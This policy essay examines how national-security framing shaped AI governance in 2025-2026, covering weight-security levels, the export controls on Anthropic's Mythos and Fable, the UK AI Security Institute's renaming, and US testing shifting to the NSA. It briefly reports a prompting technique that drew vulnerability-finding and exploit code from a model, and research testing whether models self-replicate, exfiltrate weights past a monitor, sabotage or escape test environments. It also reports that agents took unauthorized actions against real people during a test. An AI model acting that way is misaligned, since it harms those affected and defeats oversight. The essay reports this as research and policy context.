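- SL5 should stop the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Some of the recommended measures were simple, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer employees access to them. Others, such as hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model is running, needed further development. RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

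The RAND report covers theft by states, among others, but much of it is security engineering, with graded precautions and estimates of what each kind of attacker could do. It is therefore closer to risk-based framing than the chip rules are. Companies were the first to adopt its recommendations. Google DeepMind, for instance, tied the safeguards in its safety framework to RAND's levels. This is weak evidence for the filter, because companies also have commercial reasons to protect their most valuable asset.

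The United States came close to binding law in January 2025, when the Diffusion Rule made the weights of advanced closed models a controlled export, but BIS later withdrew the rule. The government now offers support to companies that want it. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. It gave the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include shared intelligence on threats, joint exercises in which friendly attackers probe a system, help with vetting staff, better physical and digital protection for data centers, and security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone"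 (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

This is much the kind of help that RAND thought SL5 would need. But the memorandum cites neither RAND nor its levels, and never uses the term "model weights". The only attack on AI companies named in this passage is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation doesn't involve stealing the weights, so a company could reach SL5 and still suffer it. Most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It also addresses the possible danger from suppliers by requiring that no company be able to disable a system the military depends on.

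Protecting weights is therefore at level 2, an official remit. Companies do not have to accept the help, and the memorandum itself provides no funding.

### The controls on Mythos and Fable

A week after signing NSPM-11, the administration took a much more forceful step, using a tool from the chip controls. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a license before any foreign national could use either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), even the company's own foreign employees.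 Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

BIS used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a license. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy forum. Applying one to the use of a model was new, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether it was lawful. The letter cited a provision on military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners from every country. Fable's users also never see its weights or code, so it is unclear what Anthropic had exported.

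The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's claim that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

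Accounts of who made the decision also differ. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, and that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. In that account, Lutnick had less influence and CAISI's tests had almost none.

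Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff and computing power for joint research, and early access to its threat reports. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

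The order bound one company for 18 days, and no one had published a proposal for it. Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and it repeated that request on the day of the order. The government acted on the danger Anthropic had described, but without the process it had asked for. Critics quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought the company had brought this on itself by announcing that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, wrote, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." If the critics are right, people who describe a technology in security terms may win official attention but lose control over how officials respond.

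The order may instead reflect the administration's conflict with Anthropic, which began in February when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Several of the president's advisers had also publicly attacked the company. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the same administration, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". He also noted that officials who were content to sell advanced chips to China had just barred Britain from using an American model. Officials with a sincere and consistent fear of foreign access would not do both.

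Even so, the episode had a lasting effect. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects security restrictions on AI to begin as overreach, soften under protest and survive in some reduced form, and Kessler's testimony supports this. When asked what would make the next company cooperate with the administration's voluntary scheme for early access to models, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

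### Security proposals that stalled

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, made AI the subject of its top annual recommendation. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking, before China did. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and give their orders the highest defense priority. The proposal had a very strong security framing, since it named a rival, described a race and invoked a famous weapons program, and it came from an official body with a security mandate.

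Congress did not create the program, and NSPM-11 instead directs agencies to buy models from several private suppliers. The administration did compare its Genesis Mission of November 2025, which aims to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project, but that is a different and much smaller program. Some opponents of the proposal were just as worried about rival states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that such a project could provoke China to sabotage it. The proposal is not placed on the scale because a recommendation alone is not sponsorship.

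Chip tracking has advanced further. Smugglers can evade an export control if nobody knows where a chip is after the sale, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make exporters find out. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee approved in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of the act's passage, that exported chips carry a "security mechanism" able to show whether someone had diverted them. The chip could reply to a signal, with the response time used to calculate its maximum distance, but periodic visits by auditors would also satisfy the text. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a smuggler with notice of an audit can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive unannounced.

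The stated purpose of the idea has changed over time. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed using chips to check that developers everywhere, including American ones, obeyed agreed rules on training large models. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a defense-adjacent think tank, argued for related mechanisms to manage national security risks and enforce export controls. By 2025 the bill's sponsors were presenting location checks as a way to stop smuggling to China. This looks like translation, although different people wrote the three texts and locating a chip is much simpler than monitoring what it does.

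The chip industry has been the main obstacle. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By November the bill was one of three on chip security that legislators hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support improves the odds, but a year earlier Congress left another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act,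 out of the final defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

| Proposal | Highest level reached | Position in early December 2026 | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | 3 | In force, and newly extended to remote use | Existing powers |
| Export licenses for model weights | 3, on paper | Rescinded in May 2025 | Existing powers |
| Help with securing weights and data centers | 2 | Voluntary partnerships | Existing powers |
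| Controls on Mythos and Fable | 3 | Lifted after 18 days | Existing powers, disputed |
| Manhattan Project-style program | None | Not adopted | New law and a large budget |
| Chip tracking | 1; arguably 2, since the 2025 AI Action Plan told agencies to explore it | Under negotiation in Congress | New law |

All six proposals had a security argument behind them, so the argument can't account for the differences in the second column. The last column explains them better. The four proposals that got furthest needed only a decision by the president or a cabinet secretary, mostly under an export control law that Congress passed in 2018, while the other two have had to wait for a legislature where chipmakers have political allies. Officials can also reverse such decisions quickly, as they did with the Diffusion Rule and Fable. The difference in who must approve a proposal is a confound for the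 security filter, because export control law already gives security proposals a short route to level 3, while a tax on AI profits would have to go through Congress however it was described.

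## The UK AI Safety Institute's new name and the range of its work

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute is a research body inside Kyle's department that tests frontier models, often before companies release them. It kept its chair, Ian Hogarth, and its place in government, and it published its plans before and after the change. Its record is therefore a fairly good test of how a security label affects the range of topics a single sponsor works on.

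### The remit of 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute in November 2023 during an international summit on AI safety. The official announcement, which Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* quotes, promised to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) turned that promise into four priorities for testing:

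1. Dual-use capabilities: how much a model could help someone commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire weapons.
2. Societal impacts: psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy.
3. System safety and security: whether a model's safeguards withstand a determined attacker.
4. Loss of control: whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt to people's attempts to intervene.

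Security was part of the institute's remit from the beginning. The paper put "both AI safety and security" in scope, and argued that only governments could run some tests because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. But the mission was to minimize surprise "to the UK and humanity", a referent object much larger than a state. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, Kyle's predecessor, worried that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, which is a structural concern. The department also listed tools that the institute might build, including one to detect bias in training data. Another, a modest legitimacy proposal, was a platform for gathering collective input into how developers train models and assess their risks.

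The institute was not a regulator and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. But it had staff and an official remit, so it was already at level 2 on the sponsorship scale fifteen months before its name included "security".

### What Kyle announced in Munich

Kyle chose the Munich Security Conference for the announcement. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A new criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

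This was a mild form of securitization. Kyle spoke of people who would use AI against Britain's institutions and way of life, but he did not name a hostile state, and he asked for research rather than emergency powers.

Freedom of speech had not been one of the institute's four priorities in 2023, so the government was partly disowning work that the institute had never planned. American politics may explain why. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the new mission as part of a British effort to align with President Trump. Earlier that week, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute a few months later. No British document gives this as the reason, but the institute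 needed a good relationship with the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

The government's statements conflicted on how much was changing. The press release announced that national security and protection from crime would become founding principles "from today", but quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Hogarth said in the same release that the focus had been on security from the start. Ten months later, the institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

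Critics saw the change as a real loss. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that it could leave many harms unaddressed, including some the government had committed to tackling. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, objected that decisions about training data might fall to the largest internet platforms instead of being debated democratically. Meyer thought the institute had stopped monitoring societal risks and no longer appeared to focus on loss of control either.

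Kyle replied to some of this on 24 February in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was handling bias elsewhere, through a program called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which helps organizations adopt AI responsibly. He added that risks might come not only from misuse but also "from the models themselves", a danger the Munich release had left out. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) called the institute "critical" to dealing with that danger.

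### What the institute worked on before and after

The institute's publications allow a check on these claims. The table compares the 2023 plan with the work that followed the renaming.

| Topic | Place in the 2023 remit | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Testing priority | Continued and grew |
| Crime | Cybercrime, within dual-use testing | Grew, with a dedicated team |
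| Loss of control | Testing priority | Grew, with large grants for outside research |
| Manipulation and misinformation | Within two of the priorities | Continued |
| Work and the economy | A concern in the foreword | Began on a small scale |
| Bias and discrimination | Within societal impacts | Ended as a focus |
| Collective input into AI development | Possible project | Not among the research domains |

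Bias had faded from the institute's work well before Munich. *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report from February 2024 (Hogarth, 2024), still listed societal impacts as an area for testing, but by then described it as the study of how interacting with AI affects people and which tasks they use it for. The AI Security Institute's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming, and none has bias as its stated subject. Hogarth was therefore roughly right about the institute's work, though Birtwistle was right about what the government had promised.

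The institute kept working on loss of control, contrary to Meyer's fear. In March 2025 its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described a search for technical solutions to misuse and loss of control. By May the institute had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet without human help. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a related test of whether a model can smuggle out a model's weights while doing legitimate work that a second model monitors. The institute also had a team working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Its *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* defined the team's subject as systems that pursue a harmful course of action on their own and "are not under human control".

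Judging by titles and summaries, about 17 of the roughly 70 blog posts between the renaming and late October 2026 concern loss of control, including sabotage, escape from a test environment, and methods of oversight, compared with two of the 25 earlier posts. Blog posts are a crude measure, but the institute's grants fit the same pattern. In February 2026 it announced 60 projects under its Alignment Project, whose total funding, including contributions from partners, had reached £27 million.

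The institute's work on society has a more mixed record. In October 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* invited grant proposals on the broader effects of deploying AI, including misinformation and changes in the labor market. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the first phase at £4 million, out of £8.5 million earmarked for the whole scheme. The institute kept the scheme after its name changed, and in April 2025 its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 winners from more than 300 applications. The winning projects' subjects included training union members about the risks of AI, the use of AI in judicial decisions, and the threat to privacy from wearable devices. Still, the £27 million for alignment is about three times what the government had earmarked for systemic safety.

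The May 2025 agenda covered six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. It described societal resilience as new for 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* sets out the four priorities that the new societal resilience team chose in July: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. The team also planned to monitor the labor market, but discrimination was not on the list. By May 2026 the institute had filed only two posts under "Societal Resilience", both from July 2025.

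That count understates the research on society, because the institute filed some of it under other headings. It studied whether chatbots misinform voters, and its experiment on political persuasion, published in *Science*, had more than 76,000 participants. In February 2026, the institute and the government's Future of Work Unit reported a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. None of these studies examines who receives the gains from higher productivity. The agenda likewise treats changes in the labor market as possible "threats to economic stability".

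The agenda gives no details of the work on dual-use science, and the institute says it cannot publish all its methods and objectives because they are sensitive. Its published work therefore probably understates the share of weapons research. Secrecy is much less likely to explain the absence of work on bias.

### Money, staff and access in late 2026

The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. Transformer reported in July that the institute had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. Its ties to the intelligence services had also grown. Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence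 agency.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its annual budget. The plan listed the grant under "AI Security", alongside £165 million for defense against biological threats and £130 million for two cybersecurity projects. It promised much less, £10 million a year, to study how AI will change jobs and industry, though the sums may cover different periods and so aren't strictly comparable.

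None of this gave the institute legal power over AI companies. In October 2024 the government was still promising "highly targeted legislation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A year later a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would say only that the government would consider compulsory testing if it came to seem useful, ITPro reported.

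The institute thus still depends on companies' consent. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and opposition politicians raised the report with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in Parliament. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path, keeping Britain in touch with the countries building the most powerful systems while calls for regulation grow louder at home. The institute had not moved from level 2 to level 3, despite its security name and growing budget.

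### Did the name narrow the agenda or protect it?

The end of the institute's work on bias supports Birtwistle's view that the renaming narrowed the agenda. The institute's criteria for choosing topics also favor security, giving priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. A tool that helps criminals defraud thousands of pensioners would easily qualify, while a hiring tool that is slightly unfair to thousands of applicants probably would not. A similar preference shaped CSET's research on the workforce.

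The timing weakens this reading. Bias had dropped out of the published testing plans a year before Munich, under the old name and a Conservative government, so the new name can't have caused that. The announcement made the omission official and harder to reverse. Kyle could fairly answer that bias still had a sponsor elsewhere in his department. But Narayan says that Britain's early access to unreleased models comes through the institute, so researchers outside it probably have to wait until a model is released to look for bias. That is a drawback, though the 2023 paper already included plans to do some of this testing after release.

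The other reading is that the name protected research on loss of control. This research was vulnerable in early 2025, when the word "safety" had fallen out of favor in Washington and Kyle's first announcement did not mention loss of control. Within ten days, Kyle had described loss of control as one of the security risks of tomorrow. The research then grew, continued after a change of prime minister, and was funded from an institute budget that the Treasury justified on security grounds.

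It is hard to show that the institute's work needed the protection of a new name. There is no sign that ministers meant to close the institute in 2025, and a few months earlier they had been expanding its grants under the old name. They also gained new reasons to fund it. In 2026 the institute found that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were improving faster than before, and during one of its own tests, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute might have won the same money under its old name. The government had committed to the institute before adopting the security language, so that language at most helped to keep and enlarge its support.

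The language of alignment research did change. In 2023 the department described loss of control as a failure of human oversight. The Alignment Project's call for proposals, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, seeks research on how to stop AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security". The technical problem is much the same, so the sponsor's own staff appear to have restated it in security terms after they had the money.

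Misinformation and bias make a more useful comparison, because Sunak's government had named both in 2023 as examples of social harm. The institute kept studying misinformation and gave up bias. Misinformation was easy to connect with security, and one of the 2025 grants went to a project on disinformation during security incidents and the risk of public disorder. Selecting topics for their relevance to security would explain the institute's choice, but so would American politics. The Trump administration was hostile to diversity programs, so a British minister who wanted its cooperation had reason to drop the word "bias" whatever he called the institute.

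## US model testing moves from published reports to classified benchmarks

Britain's institute gained money and staff under its security name. Its American counterpart, a civilian office, has also tested models for national security risks for most of its existence, but it has lost much of its influence to security agencies and the White House. In June 2026 President Trump put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends military networks, in charge of deciding which AI models warrant early government scrutiny. That month officials also told the civilian office to stop publishing its evaluations.

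### A civilian office doing security work

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and has no power over AI companies. The institute's early aims were broad. When the department announced additions to the institute's leadership team, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of safety, security, engaging civil society and working with allies.

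Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A later administration could therefore stop publishing results without breaking any promise to the companies or the public.

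In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They would jointly develop tests for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military risks. The institute, a civilian office, chaired the taskforce, and the NSA was one participant. The announcement also mentioned preventing adversaries from misusing American innovation, so the security argument for testing was in place before Trump returned to office.

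Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. A month later, his administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned what remained into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which accused the previous government of using security as a pretext. But Lutnick kept security as the office's purpose, promising in the same statement that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

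In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators could test capabilities the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies could take part through TRAINS, which had participants from more than ten agencies. The agreements also supported testing in classified environments. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change from the administration's earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

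CAISI was nevertheless in a weak position. In April the White House had removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns used to work. Later in May the Commerce Department took down the web page describing the three new agreements and gave no explanation.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

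The immediate cause of the new order was Mythos, an Anthropic model whose first version the company had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. In May, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the White House was planning a voluntary testing scheme and might have the NSA run classified tests. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days of early access to models. Earlier drafts had given it 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

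The full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with five steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and fix a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, defense officials. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
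3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses. The order states that nothing in this section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval.

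Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

| Body | Main jobs under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps to build the tests and decides which models are covered |
| Treasury | Helps to lead the work on tests and access, and forms a clearinghouse where government and companies find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs |
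| CISA, which protects civilian networks | Helps to lead the same work, issues binding instructions to civilian agencies, and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools |
| NIST, CAISI's parent | Advises on the tests and the access scheme |

The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it leaves NIST off the list of bodies the NSA director must consult before designating a model. Eighteen months earlier, CAISI's predecessor had chaired the group that included the NSA.

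The Treasury's prominence is harder to explain than the NSA's. Leicht traces it to small banks, whose worries about cyberattacks reached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quotes a source saying that companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent as a "sober actor". A finance ministry thus came to sponsor security testing because the businesses it deals with felt exposed. The Paris School, which focuses on police, soldiers and spies, would not have predicted this.

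The House Republican Policy Committee wrote in its summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that the scheme would give the government an "early look" at powerful models and make it more aware of security risks. Access is optional, but the NSA designation that precedes it is not. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote on X that the NSA designates a model using a test "you can't see or contest". Breaking Defense (2026), which quoted Koopman, added that developers may never learn the results, because the order requires the agencies to share them only "as appropriate".

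In July the Congressional Research Service also warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days proved too short. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse for 2027. The scheme is at level 2 on the sponsorship scale, an official program, the same level as government testing under Biden. The order changed who was in charge of testing but did not make it binding.

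### The halt to publication

In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause had exceptions. On 17 July NIST (2026) released an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That month CAISI and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them.

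CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows some of what readers lose when such reports stop. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with general abilities close to those of an American model from six months earlier and hacking abilities close to those of one from February. The 21-page report included margins of error and described its methods in appendices, so a researcher who disagreed could say where the test went wrong. The order offers outsiders nothing comparable for the NSA's benchmark.

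The administration then kept the rules secret as well as the results. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the access scheme, and that a White House official said it was complete by the August deadline. On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group of companies. They had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), which quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology.

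People briefed on the meetings described some of the text's contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Covered models are closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though the text defines neither. During a review, the government must store the model in a high-security environment, limit access and log every user. Several officials carry out the review, rather than a single office. Officials encouraged companies to hand over models close to their final form. Outsiders could not tell who would qualify as a trusted partner or whether a foreign government could be one.

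The exclusion of open-weight models is hard to explain on security grounds. A developer can't recall such a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards, so examining it before release would be especially valuable. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) suggests another motive. On the day officials told companies about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross urged other countries to adopt American open models. Commercial competition with China seems to have limited what the government was willing to treat as a threat.

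### The NSA gains while CAISI loses

Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that this could mean anything from using a company's ordinary service to testing an unreleased system, and that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the new scheme was fully working. The NSA was already experimenting with Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency also decides which models are dangerously good at hacking. Being a customer for such models gives it expertise for that job, but also an interest in getting them early.

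CAISI had little influence even when its own department acted. According to Transformer, it was as peripheral to the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as it had been to the controls on Mythos and Fable. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director took over temporarily.

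AI policy moved still closer to the president and the intelligence agencies in the autumn. On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

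By early November the center still had no permanent head. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites two former government officials who said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story also says that the center had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and more money, since Congress allocates it only $10 million a year.

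NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's description of its work, now says that the center will "lead unclassified evaluations" of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center therefore keeps a role in unclassified testing, but in hacking, the field that worries the government most, the tests that trigger the scheme are classified and the NSA makes the decision.

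This complicates the idea of a security filter. Pre-release testing kept its official backing under a new administration hostile to "safety", and the security framing probably helped. But the framing did not protect CAISI, the office that had done the testing, even though CAISI also described its work in terms of national security. Once officials accept that a problem is a security matter, agencies with clearances, secret knowledge and large budgets can claim to be better at handling it.

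Securitization was one of several causes. Burns lost the job before the order existed, apparently because of a quarrel with Anthropic. Congress has also never passed a separate law defining the center's duties, so the White House could easily bypass it. Transformer describes a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the center's functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million, while a larger draft would authorize $100 million. In July, Senator Warner's office (2026) published the text of a bill on testing frontier models before their public release.

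### The argument over secrecy

Two members of Congress from opposite parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser in a letter his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that published evaluations help other researchers and companies build better tests. CAISI's findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had also helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. But Budd praised the NSA's expertise, warned that adversaries might steal American technology, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". He wanted the two agencies to work together.

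Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, was more critical. In an August letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked why the White House had removed CAISI's directors and stopped its reports. He also wrote that under Trump's AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate", but its latest evaluations reportedly no longer included that material. He asked for an answer by 1 September.

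In their letters, Budd and Khanna both defend a civilian office's openness largely as useful against China, and neither letter rests its case on the public's right to know how dangerous an AI product is. They may also care about that right, but each evidently thought rivalry with China was the argument most likely to persuade this administration.

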